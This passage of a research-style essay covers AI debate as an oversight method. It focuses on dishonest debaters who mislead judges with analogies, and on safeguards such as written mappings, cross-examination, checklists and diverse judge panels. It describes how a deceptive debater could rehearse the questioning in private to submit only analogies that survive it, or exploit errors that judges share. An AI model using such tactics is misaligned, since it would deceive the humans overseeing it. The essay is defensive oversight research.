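There is a serious case for banning analogies. A debater who can search through many comparisons will nearly always find one that fits, so a fitting comparison tells the judge little. The choice of comparison can also decide the conclusion in advance. Someone who thinks future AI systems will be dangerous may compare them to a chimpanzee, which can maul the people who raised it, while someone who thinks the opposite could pick a golden retriever. Neither animal is much evidence about AI, but each leaves the judge with a definite picture. A ban would push both sides to argue about how developers train the systems, and an opponent can dispute particular facts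 about that.

Banning analogies would deprive the honest debater of useful explanations, be hard to enforce, and exclude some real evidence. For example, the best guide to whether a research project will finish on time may be how long similar projects took. A designer can keep that evidence by requiring the debater to first describe a class of cases, such as every project of that size that a laboratory began in the past five years, and then report all of them. The opponent can still dispute the description of the class, but no longer has to answer a single hand-picked success.

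One compromise is to allow comparisons only as explanations. The judge can then strike out the comparison and ask whether the remaining statements still support the answer. Without the ship, the dishonest debater has said only that melting ice releases its air, which implies nothing about the water level. But the judge can't forget the ship on demand, and the crime experiments suggest that a comparison can affect how people interpret whatever follows it. A dishonest debater whose comparison is challenged can also defend it by saying it was only an explanation.

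Debaters should have to label each comparison as explanation or support when they first make it. If they later relabel a supporting comparison as explanation, the judge should disregard it and assess the remaining argument. A ban on analogies probably makes more sense for subjects such as mathematics, where a judge can often follow the direct argument step by step. In other subjects, it seems better to allow analogies as support if the debater writes out how they work.

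### A written mapping and a general claim

Before the opponent replies, the debater would fill in a short form, listing the matching parts, explaining what produces the outcome in the source case, and stating a general claim that covers both cases. For the ship, the general claim might be that a floating object lowers the water level around it when it loses the air inside it.

This statement was missing from the ship argument. Once it is on the form, the honest debater can attack it as false, and the next round can be limited to it. Barnes and Christiano's structured physics debates narrowed disputes in this way. Each debater made several claims, the other side objected to some of them, and one claim and its objection became the subject of the next round. The judge decided the debate on the final round. Under their later rules, a debater also had to give up a little of its score to choose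 the next subject, so that nobody could stall by repeatedly returning to the same point.

An honest debater may state the general claim too broadly, for instance by forgetting that ice could have a steel ball frozen inside it. The rules could allow one amendment and require that the judge see both versions. Adding "unless something denser than water is frozen inside" would hardly weaken the honest debater's argument, because the cube in the puzzle has only air trapped in it. But if the dishonest debater narrows the general claim until it covers only ice cubes with bubbles in them, the claim merely repeats the answer in dispute, and the ship no longer supports it.

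The form should also limit the number of matching parts, perhaps to six, because a debater could hide the important one among fifty. It should have its own word allowance, because an honest debater who had to fit the mapping into a 100-word turn would have little room to argue.

Carro and colleagues used a related rule in their debates about little-known technology. Each debater had to argue throughout from a general position that matched its answer, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The researchers worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise use ambiguous wording and end up arguing for the same view. Every debate followed this rule, so the results can't show whether it made judges more accurate.

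### Cross-examining an earlier copy

A written mapping can still be vague, and a debater can interpret it differently as the debate goes on. Cross-examination makes this harder. It works in three steps:

1. The software saves a copy of a debater whenever that debater makes a statement.
2. Later, the opponent puts a question to the saved copy, which has seen nothing that happened after the statement.
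3. The opponent may quote the answer to the judge. The questioning itself stays out of the main transcript, so it takes up none of the judge's time unless someone quotes it.

The copy doesn't know which part of its argument is under attack, so it can't tailor its answer to protect that part. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater could ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" included the air or only the ice. If the copy says only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from that displacement to the spilling water, since the total displacement hasn't grown. If the copy includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge both. If a copy refuses to answer, the honest debater can quote the refusal, because a debater shouldn't be able to rely on a claim that it won't explain.

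Human debaters can't be copied the way AI debaters can, so in the physics debates, a debater who got an unexpected answer could take the debate back to the original statement. The other debater then settled what the statement meant, and they continued from there. This depended on good faith. Barnes and Christiano also devised a version with teams of two, in which a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate answered the question. They thought cross-examination helped but published no success rate.

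The theoretical case is stronger. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, summarise it. With cross-examination and debaters of unlimited computing power, a judge that runs in polynomial time can get correct answers to any problem in NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and is probably larger. They add that nobody knows whether this carries over to debaters with realistic limits. (Holland and colleagues study a formal protocol in which "cross-examination" means something narrower. One debater reports a series of probabilities, and the other may stop at any of them and dispute it. The judge then settles that one claim.)

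Cross-examination can make a debater commit to a meaning, but it doesn't help if neither side can find the flaw. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* offers a newer protocol for such arguments, with guarantees that hold in the worst case, as long as small changes in the judgements along the way don't alter the conclusion.

Buhl and colleagues also have to assume that people reliably reward correct answers to the questions they are finally asked. That assumption is doubtful if the final question is whether ice is like a ship. The questioning should continue until the judge has a more definite question to decide, such as whether plain ice floats.

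Dishonest debaters can use cross-examination too. They might ask a question so obscure that two copies of an honest debater give different answers, then present the difference as a contradiction. Judges should ignore an inconsistency unless it changes the mapping or the general claim.

### Arguing about what true statements add up to

If the rules make debaters dispute one statement at a time, the honest debater has nothing to dispute when every statement is true. Meta-debate adds a question to each round: which answer is better supported by everything said in the round, if all of it is accepted? The honest debater can choose to argue about that question instead of a particular statement.

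In the ice cube debate, the honest debater could accept all the true statements about the ship and the ice and dispute only the claim that losing air is enough to lower the water, which a flooded wooden boat disproves.

If the debater has already written the missing step on the form as a general claim, a meta-debate may be unnecessary. A meta-debate is more useful when a debater implies a comparison without stating it, for example by saying that the ice "founders" as its air escapes. The opponent can then ask what "founders" adds to the argument.

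Because the question is broad, a dishonest debater who is losing on a small point could use it to return to the overall picture. To prevent this, the rules could require whoever starts a meta-debate to name the missing step. Barnes and Christiano reported no separate results for meta-debate.

### Openings written at the same time

A debater who speaks first can set the framework for the whole debate. If both debaters write their openings without seeing each other's, the judge at least gets two frameworks. Michael and colleagues gave this as one reason for simultaneous openings. Their other reason was that a dishonest debater has to invent a story before seeing the honest debater's argument, and so can't shape the story around it.

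After the openings, their debaters took turns, because judges found a continuous line of argument easier to follow. But taking turns gives one debater the last word. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had four AI models debate moral dilemmas and matters of opinion before an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker by a wide margin in five of the six pairings of models. These questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether accuracy suffered. In the detective debates, people seemed to favour the first speaker instead, so a designer can't assume that speaking order always helps the same side.

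Other researchers have made every round simultaneous. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models debated policy in three rounds and never saw the opponent's speech from the current round. The later study by Carro and colleagues, with human judges, did the same and used each debate in both orders, which is possible only if neither speech in a round answers the other.

Simultaneous openings followed by alternating replies seem best for analogies, because a judge needs to see the reply to a mapping right after the mapping. The judge will still read one opening before the other, so their order should vary between judges.

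### Space for a reply

An honest debater with few words left may decide that a silly comparison needs no answer. Michael and colleagues' judges got about 24 debates wrong, and in about five of these, one cause was that a debater did not respond to the other side. In pilot debates without questions from the judge, honest debaters also tended to stop too early because they overestimated how convincing they had been. An expert who finds the difference between steel and ice obvious could easily make that mistake.

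The rules could set aside, say, 50 words that a debater can use only to answer a comparison. They could also require the judge to wait for the reply before deciding. Michael and colleagues found that a third of wrong verdicts in debates came either after a single round or just after the judge had switched sides, and they suggest requiring one more round in both situations. In the detective debates, Liu and colleagues barred new evidence from the final speeches. Barring new comparisons as well would stop a dishonest debater from introducing one, such as the punctured rubber ring, when nobody can answer it.

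There is some evidence that replies add little. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* compared debate with a setup where two consultants argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. The judge was almost as accurate with the consultants, so either the debaters weren't refuting each other properly or the judge wasn't learning from their refutations. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, however, an extra reply made up for a weaker judge.

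Neither experiment looked at analogies. When debaters can quote a hidden text, the quotations may give the judge enough evidence to decide even if nobody replies. A bad comparison contains no such evidence, so a judge who can't see the flaw unaided needs the reply. Reserving 50 words for it is a small enough change to be worth trying, though the dishonest debater gets the same 50 words to attack a sound comparison.

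### The ship under questioning

An invented exchange shows how the rules would work together. The dishonest debater offers the ship as support. In the written mapping, the hull corresponds to the ice, the air in the hull to the bubble, and the dock to the glass. The general claim is that a floating object lowers the water when it loses its air.

The honest debater asks the copy saved at that point, "The steel ends up at the bottom of the dock. What in the glass corresponds to the steel?"

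The copy could answer "the ice". The honest debater would then ask whether ice without air is denser than water, and the judge has seen plain ice cubes float. If the copy answers "the melted ice", it implies that water is denser than water. It could say that something heavy is frozen inside the cube, but the puzzle mentions only air. Nothing in the glass is denser than water, so the debater who made the comparison has to drop it or deny that the steel matters.

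Suppose the copy says, "The material makes no difference, only the air does." The honest debater quotes this to the judge and shows that the general claim is false by bringing up the wooden boat, which also loses its air when it floods but stays afloat and leaves the water level unchanged. If the dishonest debater now says that the ship was only an illustration, the judge strikes out the ship analogy and finds no other reason to think the level falls.

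The judge still doesn't know what happens to the water level when the ice melts, because the failure of the ship analogy doesn't rule out a rise. So the honest debater states the principle about displaced water and adds a counter-analogy. A glass of water filled to the brim, with plain ice floating in it, doesn't overflow when the ice melts.

This counter-analogy has to pass the same test. The dishonest debater asks a copy of the honest one, "What plays the part of the bubble?" Nothing does, because plain ice has no bubble, and the debate is about the bubble. The counter-analogy supports the answer only if the honest debater adds that air weighs almost nothing, so a bubble makes the cube float higher without making it push aside noticeably more water.

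The dishonest debater's next question, "Would the glass overflow if the level *fell*?", weakens the analogy more. It wouldn't, so a glass that doesn't overflow shows only that the level hasn't risen, while this opponent argues that it falls. The honest debater has to amend the comparison to say that the glass is still full to the brim after the ice has melted, which is true and which anyone can check in a kitchen. The honest answer was right all along, but the first version of the analogy didn't support it against this opponent.

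### Choosing a reply

The honest debater answered the ship analogy with a disanalogy, a counter-analogy and a direct explanation of why the level stays the same.

The direct account should usually come first if it is short and the judge can follow each step. It addresses the question directly, so it still applies when the opponent switches from a ship to a rubber ring. It fails if the judge doesn't understand a concept in it or has no reason to believe the principle it relies on. Sometimes the honest debater can't give a direct account because what they know comes from seeing thousands of examples.

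Pointing out a disanalogy works well when the judge has already accepted the comparison as a reason for the wrong answer and a single difference undermines it. The debater has to say why the difference matters, or the judge may dismiss it as a quibble. Even a decisive disanalogy removes only that reason, and the opponent may have others.

A counter-analogy needs more support when a debater uses it to argue for an answer than when they use it to refute a general claim. The wooden boat refutes a general claim, which takes only one clear exception. The full glass supports an answer, so it needs its own mapping and is open to all the same objections as the ship. Using a counter-analogy this way can also leave the judge with two rival pictures, and the judge may choose the more striking one. That risk is worth taking mainly when the judge has adopted the opponent's whole way of seeing the problem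 and needs another to replace it.

An honest debater with little space can often combine the disanalogy and the direct account, as in this 30-word example: "The water in the dock falls because steel sinks, and nothing in the glass sinks. Floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and melts into that same weight."

### How much a surviving mapping is worth

When debaters can search freely for comparisons, finding one that fits an answer is almost no evidence that the answer is true. Questioning the comparison can make it somewhat better evidence if mappings for true answers hold up more often than mappings for false ones.

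Suppose mappings survive questioning 80% of the time when they support the true answer and 20% of the time when they support the false one. A mapping that survives then favours its debater's answer by 0.8 / 0.2, or 4 to 1, so a judge who was 50% confident in that answer should become 80% confident. A mapping that fails counts 4 to 1 against the answer. The failure of the ship comparison counts against the answer only because a debater with the right answer would usually have found a mapping that holds up, not because it shows what melting ice does.

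But a judge may misread the questioning and think a failed mapping survived or a surviving one failed. If this happens with probability *e* in either direction, the judge sees a true-side mapping survive with probability 0.8 − 0.6*e* and a false-side one with probability 0.2 + 0.6*e*. The last column below is for debates in which both sides offer a mapping and the judge thinks only one survived. The calculation assumes the two results are independent.

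| Chance of misreading | Strength of one survival | Judge should move from 50% to | If only one of two mappings survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 to 1 | 80% | 94% |
| 10% | 2.8 to 1 | 74% | 89% |
| 20% | 2.1 to 1 | 68% | 82% |
| 30% | 1.6 to 1 | 62% | 73% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |

If judges misread one result in five, the evidence loses nearly half its strength. Nobody has measured how often judges misread questioning about a mapping. In Michael and colleagues' 154 debates, judges missing a clear argument from the honest side contributed to about nine wrong verdicts, or 6% of debates. Judges probably missed such arguments more often than that, because they may also have missed some in debates they judged correctly. They were also experienced, and many future judges won't be.

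The 20% figure also has to describe the mappings that a trained debater actually submits. A dishonest debater might rehearse the questioning in private and submit only a mapping that it expects to survive. If it can try five independent mappings and predict the results perfectly, it will find a survivor 67% of the time. An honest debater who does the same will almost always find one. Survival then favors honesty by only about 1.5 to 1, so a judge who starts at 50% should move only to 60%, even without any misreading. Keeping the questions secret until the debater has submitted the mapping would help only partly, because the two debaters are often copies of the same model and the dishonest one may be good at guessing what the other will ask.

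## Training, selecting and combining judges

Debate rules can expose the flaw in a comparison, but the judge still has to give that flaw the right weight. Developers can train judges to do this, give them a checklist, choose people who are already good at it, or have several judges vote. Nobody appears to have tested any of these measures on misleading analogies in debates, so the evidence comes from other tasks, and much of it is thin.

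### What training would have to fix

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) examines 24 debates that an AI judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, decided wrongly. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic problems, the judge made a logical error of its own, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the winner's argument. The other 12 debates were about general factual questions. In six, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater interpreted it to suit the wrong answer. In two, the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to look at only part of the question.

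The errors in the logic debates are the most worrying for analogies. An honest debater can point out that steel is denser than water and melted ice isn't, and still lose to an opponent's analogy with a ship. Training judges to spot flaws may therefore miss the main difficulty. They also need practice at deciding whether a flaw already pointed out is fatal or trivial.

Better judges can't correct every kind of mistake. Khan and colleagues found that human judges sometimes misread a debate or missed key evidence, but that most wrong verdicts came from the honest debater arguing badly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe an informal debate about theoretical computer science in which a layperson believed the lying debater because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking,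 and so never corrected the misunderstanding. For the next debate, the researchers let a judge ask questions throughout, which took much less effort than a course in reasoning would.

### Teaching people to assess comparisons

Irving and Askell suggest that practice, debiasing and argument mapping might make people better judges, and ask which works best. They had no results for debate, but cite an encouraging precedent from forecasting. In the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, brief training in probability made people better at predicting world events, and the benefit was still there one to two years later. Judging debates differs from forecasting, though, because a debater trained on a judge's verdicts adapts to that judge's weaknesses.

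A course on analogies could begin with Walton's critical questions. Judges would practise them on short arguments with known answers, and learn to ask the debaters any question that they, as judges, can't answer. A judge who knows no physics may not think of a wooden boat, but can still ask both sides for a case where an object loses its air and the water level stays the same.

In another exercise, judges compare two cases and write down what they share. For example, a trainer might describe a steel hull that floods and sinks, and a rowing boat whose crew throws a heavy anchor overboard. The water level falls in both cases, but only the hull loses its air, so air can't be the general explanation. In both, something denser than water was floating, or riding in something that floated, and now lies on the bottom. A judge who has worked this out has a good chance of seeing what is wrong with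 the ship argument. The experiment with the hawk and the hunter gives some reason for optimism, because people recognised a shared plot when they had both stories in front of them. But it tested memory and judgement rather than training, so it can't show whether someone who learned from hulls and anchors would do better in a debate about rent caps.

Argument mapping means drawing a diagram of the claims in an argument and the reasons for each. It would probably help most when every statement is true and the mistake is a missing step, because a judge who draws an arrow from "the ice loses its air" to "the water falls" has to ask what justifies the arrow. But a diagram can also make a bad argument look rigorous if the argument has a neat causal structure, as the ship argument does.

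A judge can also consider the opposite: imagine that the other answer is right and ask what would then be different about the debate. The opponent already does part of this work, but the judge still has to ask how easily the debater could have found the comparison even if the other answer were right. For instance, the dishonest debater could tell the story of the ship whether or not the water level falls.

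AI judges have an advantage over human judges because developers can retrain them as the debaters improve. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* tested this on a task in which AI systems reveal parts of an image to a judge. With a fixed judge, consultancy became less accurate as the consultant grew more capable, while debate's accuracy stayed level. When the researchers trained the judge on the evidence it was receiving, debate was about as effective as consultancy. A judge that keeps learning may therefore have less need for an opposing debater. But this training requires correct labels, which aren't available for the debates that matter most.

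### Why warnings can make things worse

The simplest training is to warn judges that debaters may use misleading comparisons. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which generic warnings, labels on AI-written text and information about sources were not enough to help people tell persuasive presentation from sound reasoning. In their own study, judges who correctly identified the side using rhetoric chose that side less often, but most judges did not identify it.

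A warning can make a judge reject more comparisons without making the judge better at telling misleading ones from sound ones. The invented figures below show the difference between these two effects. They assume that sound comparisons always support the true answer and that misleading ones always support the false answer.

| Judge | Accepts sound comparisons | Accepts misleading ones | An accepted comparison favours its answer by | A rejected one counts against it by |
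|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 80% | 50% | 1.6 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Warned | 48% | 30% | 1.6 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| Trained to tell them apart | 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 |

The warned judge accepts fewer misleading analogies, but it also rejects more than half of the sound ones, and the ones it still accepts are no more trustworthy than before. A trainer who tested it only on misleading analogies would miss this and call the warning a success. The warning also makes it harder for an honest debater who needs the cup of water to explain displacement. Training with this judge would teach debaters to avoid analogies, sound or not.

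Punishing debaters for misleading comparisons carries a similar risk. Judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues developed a strong norm against lying. The researchers expect penalties for exposed lies to become more useful as debaters improve, but they also mention that a dishonest debater may convince the judge that the honest one has lied. This is easier with analogies, because the things compared always differ in some way that an opponent can present as proof of bad faith.

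Training material should contain equal numbers of sound and misleading comparisons, with some of the sound ones vivid and some of the misleading ones dull. Trainers should score judges on both kinds. Otherwise judges may learn to treat a vivid comparison as a sign of a wrong answer.

### A checklist to complete before the verdict

Liu and colleagues propose that debate judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide. They take the idea from *Blinking on the Bench* (2007), by Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, which found that court judges often rely on quick intuition. *Blinking on the Bench* recommended checklists, among other remedies. According to Liu and colleagues, such measures have made decisions vary less from one court judge to another. This is useful in court, where similar cases should be treated alike, but it is weaker evidence that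 the measures would help debate judges, who might agree because the same misleading analogy had persuaded them all.

A checklist for analogies can fit on one page. The judge fills in the first six rows for each comparison that a debater offers as support, here the dishonest debater's ship and the honest debater's cup of water:

| Question | Ship | Cup of water |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What result does the debater carry over? | The water level falls | The water level stays the same |
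| 2. What produces that result in the familiar case? | The debater says the loss of air; the opponent says the density of steel | The water tipped out takes up the space that the floating cup pushed aside |
| 3. Does the disputed case work in the same way? | No, because melted ice is no denser than water | Yes, because melted ice is water of the same weight |
| 4. Does any other case share that feature but turn out differently? | Yes, a wooden boat loses its air and the level stays the same | Nobody has offered one |
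| 5. What difference has the opponent pointed out, and what is the answer to it? | Steel sinks and meltwater doesn't; no answer | The cup has no bubble; the air weighs almost nothing |
| 6. What supports the debater's answer without the comparison? | Nothing | The principle about displaced water |
| 7. Which answer has more support now? | | The level stays the same |
| 8. Have you changed sides since the last round? | | If so, read another round before deciding |

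The judge answers the last two questions once for the whole debate. If a comparison fails in rows 2 to 5, the judge discards it and doesn't count it as support for the other side. In this debate, the honest answer wins because the cup comparison passes and the principle directly supports that answer.

The judge can copy some of these answers from the transcript, but rows 2 and 3 may need physics that the judge doesn't know. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) treats limited attention and limited expertise as separate bottlenecks in human supervision. A checklist can help with attention, and although it can't supply expertise, it shows the judge exactly what to ask about. If the debaters disagree over row 2 and the judge can't tell who is right, the judge should write "don't know" and ask for a third case.

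The students in Holyoak and Simon's libel experiments changed their opinion of the analogies to fit their verdicts, and a judge who fills in the checklist after deciding could do the same. The software should therefore lock the answers to the first six rows before requesting a decision. This is only a partial remedy, because the students' opinions had begun to shift before they gave a final verdict.

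Row 8 uses an extra round, which Michael and colleagues suggested but did not test. For analogies, the extra round is most useful if the debater who has just lost the judge's support must answer the comparison that swayed the judge. The rule delays right decisions as well as wrong ones, but one more round is worth the delay if the verdict will be used to train an AI system.

All this takes time. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists as an open question whether giving people more time to reflect helps or hurts alignment, since slower judges produce less training data. A judge who spends 15 minutes on each debate instead of 10 will decide a third fewer debates in the same total time. The agenda also notes that judges use their time best by deciding both very easy and very hard questions quickly. That suggests using the checklist only when a comparison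 could change the verdict.

### Choosing people who judge well

Barnes and Christiano screened the judges for their physics debates. Candidates had to answer all five reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. The second requirement makes sense because someone who knows physics can answer the ice cube question without a debate, so their verdict shows little about whether debate helps people who don't know physics.

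It isn't clear that candidates who do well on a test of general reasoning also resist misleading comparisons. A screening test for analogies could give them short debates on unfamiliar subjects. In half of the debates, the honest side would use a sound comparison, and in the other half, the dishonest side would use a misleading one. Candidates would have to do well on both halves, because accepting every comparison would lead to a bad score on the second half and rejecting every comparison would lead to a bad score on the first.

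Irving and Askell ask whether we can find good judges and whether their skill carries over to new subjects. They hope for "superjudges" like Tetlock's superforecasters, amateurs who consistently outperformed their peers and many professionals over several years. If skill at judging debates about physics doesn't carry over to debates about law, nobody can safely use the same people for questions whose answers are unknown. A screening test should therefore include at least one subject that the training didn't cover.

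Irving and Askell also suggest that debate may have a threshold of judge ability, above which the debaters help judges correct their own biases and below which debate amplifies those biases. They call this only an intuition, but some later evidence from AI judges fits it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), found that debate improved on consultancy when the weaker model was above a certain level of capability. If people have a threshold too, screening out the worst judges could do more good than searching for the best. However, Khan and colleagues found that judges differed less in debate than in consultancy, so selecting judges may make less difference in debate.

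Designers also need a way to recognise good judges on questions without a known answer. Irving and Askell mention comparing a person's verdicts with those of other judges, of people given more time, or of experts. Agreement with other judges is easy to measure, and Khan and colleagues chose their judges partly on that basis, but people who agree may also make the same mistakes. If the ship argument persuades most of a group, a filter for agreement will remove the people who saw through it.

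Judges' prior beliefs also affect the outcome. In debates about COVID-19, Rahman and colleagues found a gain of 15.2 percentage points for judges with mainstream beliefs and a statistically insignificant gain of 4.7 points for sceptical judges. A designer can't select judges for correct beliefs, because on a real question nobody knows which beliefs are correct. It may be better to prefer people without a firm opinion. Carro and colleagues found that people who were less confident before a debate improved by about four points more than confident people, though this difference could easily be chance.

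### Why more judges don't remove a shared mistake

Using several judges has a mathematical justification, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. If each judge is right more than half the time and the judges err independently, a majority is right more often than any one of them, and adding judges makes the majority more reliable. If seven independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority verdict is right 71% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 29% of the time.

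A misleading comparison can turn the better situation into the worse one, because it pushes all the judges in the same direction. Let *m* be the strength of the honest debater's case and *b* the pull of the misleading comparison, both the same for every judge. Judge *i* also has a personal error *e<sub>i</sub>*, which is zero on average. The judge's leaning towards the right answer is *m* − *b* + *e<sub>i</sub>*, and the average leaning of *n* judges is

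*m* − *b* + (*e*<sub>1</sub> + … + *e<sub>n</sub>*)/*n*.

As the panel grows, the personal errors cancel out and the last term shrinks towards zero, but the pull *b* does not change. If *b* is larger than *m*, adding judges only makes the wrong verdict more certain.

Suppose that one debate in ten contains a comparison strong enough to mislead the judges. Each judge is right 40% of the time in those debates and 88% of the time in the others. Assume also that the judges' errors are independent within each kind of debate.

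| Number of judges | Right in ordinary debates | Right when the comparison misleads | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 40% | 83.2% |
| 3 | 96% | 35% | 89.9% |
| 7 | 99.5% | 29% | 92.4% |
| 25 | Over 99.9% | 15% | 91.5% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 2% | 90.2% |

A panel of seven is clearly more accurate than one judge, but a panel of 101 is less accurate than a panel of seven. The overall figures also hide the problem, since a designer who saw accuracy rise from 83% with one judge to 92% with seven would probably be pleased. Training could then make the problem much worse, because a debater rewarded for winning will learn which comparisons beat the panel and use them more often. If half of all debates contained such a comparison, one judge and a panel of seven would each be right 64% of the time, and a panel of 101 would be right only 51% of the time.

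In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), which Carro and colleagues summarise, Voudouris, Witte and Akata similarly argue on theoretical grounds that systematic errors by judges can let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury may reduce the danger. Diversity helps if it keeps the same comparison from misleading every judge. In the example above, suppose the misleading comparison lowers the accuracy of only three of the seven judges to 40%, while the other four are still right 88% of the time. The majority is then right in 88% of those debates, up from 29% when the comparison affects all seven.

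### How different the judges need to be

Panels of AI judges are often less diverse than their size suggests. *SLMJury* (2026) combined five small models into every possible panel of three and asked them whether given answers were correct. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single model. Three independent judges as good as that model would have reached about 97%. The gain was small because the best models shared most of their mistakes. These models judged answers without hearing a debate, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to differ more when responding to a misleading analogy.

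Carro and colleagues told some AI judges to hold a true belief about a debate's general subject and others a false one, then had them discuss their verdict as a panel after the debate. In panels of seven that mixed different models and assigned backgrounds, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during the discussion. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, it went from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the mixed panels, outnumbered judges who were right switched to the wrong answer 11% of the time, while outnumbered judges who were wrong switched to the right one 28% of the time. The panels of copies showed no such advantage for the right answer.

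This is the best experimental support so far for diverse juries, but the diverse panels differed in both their models and their assigned backgrounds, so either could explain the improvement. The researchers also didn't test simple voting in diverse panels. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven didn't significantly change final accuracy, and adding two AI models to a discussion with a human judge didn't clearly improve that person's verdicts. Carro and colleagues also point out that their debaters argued fixed positions, whereas Voudouris, Witte and Akata are more concerned with the worst case, in which a debater looks for a claim that will mislead the whole jury.

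For analogies, the diversity that matters is in what judges already know. A sailor, a plumber and a cook might each find a different comparison natural, and the sailor may see at once why a misleading comparison with a ship fails. Three people of different ages and nationalities who have never thought about buoyancy could all accept it. A designer can measure this by giving candidate judges the same misleading comparisons, with known answers, and recording who falls for which. If two judges are each wrong in 20% of debates and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in about 4%. If both are wrong in 15%, the second judge adds little. Debaters learn new comparisons during training, so the designer would have to repeat these measurements.

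The panel's rules can also waste its diversity. When Carro and colleagues required three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels where most judges had started with a true belief, it fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Separate votes avoid this, but then a judge who thinks of the wooden boat can't tell the others about it. To share such ideas, judges could each submit questions and counterexamples before voting, without saying which side they favour. The debaters would answer these in front of the whole panel, and the judges would then vote separately. They would all have heard about the wooden boat, without pressure to agree with the judge who mentioned it.

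## Testing whether the safeguards work

A designer who has adopted some of these rules and trained some judges still needs to know whether misleading analogies still sway them. Researchers could test this directly by running the same debates with and without analogies, under ordinary and safeguarded rules, and counting how often judges choose the right answer.

### Eight versions of each debate

The researchers start with questions whose answers they know but the judges don't. They assign one AI debater the right answer and the other the wrong one. If debaters could choose, the results might look good even if judges simply trusted them. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a procedure called OpenTrust, in which an AI system picks its own answer and the judge always believes it. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose, it argued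 for the correct answer to school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would score well without any oversight.

Each question appears in four versions:

| Who has an analogy | What the researchers learn |
|---|---|
| Neither side | How accurate judges are without analogies |
| Honest side only | How much a sound analogy helps |
| Dishonest side only | How much a misleading analogy hurts |
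| Both sides | Whether the two cancel out |

The researchers run all four under ordinary rules and again with safeguards, making eight conditions. The safeguards include a written mapping, cross-examination, a reserved reply and the judge's checklist. Each judge sees only one debate, so a comparison made in one debate can't affect how the judge decides another.

A side without an analogy gets a literal passage of the same length that makes the same claims about the disputed case. For the ship argument, it might read: "The bubble helps the cube float. When the cube melts, the air escapes and the ice no longer sticks up above the surface. With the air gone, the level in the glass must drop." *Creative Argumentation* provides some precedent for this method, comparing how readily people accept a faulty argument when its key term is literal and when it is metaphorical.

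The analogy and the literal passage can't match perfectly, because the fact that a sinking ship lowers the water in a dock doesn't belong in a literal passage about ice. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the picture and the apparent evidence. To separate them, researchers could add a few debates with a dull version of the same analogy, about "a vessel that admits water". They should also check that the passages don't differ in other ways. Marusich and colleagues compared the length, readability and emotional tone of their AI-written explanations, and used two language models to confirm that the versions meant to persuade were more persuasive.

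The debate should continue after the passage, unlike in the detective debates, so that the opponent can reply. Both sets of rules should allow the same total number of words. Otherwise, safeguarded debates might do better just because the honest debater had more words.

### Using the strongest analogies

Debaters can search for persuasive analogies, so testing one picked at random would understate the danger. A strong model should write 30 analogies for each side of each question, and a panel of AI judges should pick the most persuasive. Liu and colleagues also used AI models to screen their debates, and the debates that passed shifted people's verdicts too.

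The model should also write 30 literal versions of the chosen analogy, and the panel should again keep the most persuasive. If researchers instead compared the best of 30 analogies with the model's first literal passage, they would partly be measuring the benefit of having 30 tries.

Testers also have to search for misleading analogies separately under each set of rules. A dishonest debater who expects cross-examination will look for an analogy that survives it, which may not be the one that works best on an unprepared judge. Testing safeguards only against analogies chosen under ordinary rules would make them look more effective than they are.

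### Accuracy and the shift towards the analogy

The first outcome is accuracy, the share of judges who choose the right answer. The second is how far judges shift towards whichever side has the analogy. Researchers need both because average accuracy can hide the shift, as it did in the detective debates.

Liu and colleagues measured the shift by giving each debate a value *X*. It is +1 if the first speaker's side uses the technique, −1 if the other side does, and 0 if neither does. They then fitted the model

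log-odds of choosing the first side = *α* + *βX*.

Here *α* is the judges' general leaning towards the first side, and *β* is the pull of the technique. If *σ* converts log-odds into a probability, the shift is

Δ = ½ [*σ*(*α* + *β*) − *σ*(*α* − *β*)].

A technique's average effect is half the difference between the chance that judges choose a side when that side uses the technique and the chance that they choose it when the opponent does. The difference includes both what the side gains from using the technique and what it loses when the opponent uses it, so halving it gives the average of the two, which was 8.6 points in the data.

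In the proposed experiment, the shift is half the difference between accuracy when only the honest side has an analogy and accuracy when only the dishonest side does. This equals the average of the benefit from an honest analogy and the harm from a dishonest one, each measured against debates with no analogy. Researchers should report the benefit and the harm separately. A shift of 6 points could mean that honest analogies raise accuracy by 11 points and dishonest ones lower it by 1, or that the figures are 1 and 11, and only the first result would be encouraging.

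### How many judges the experiment needs

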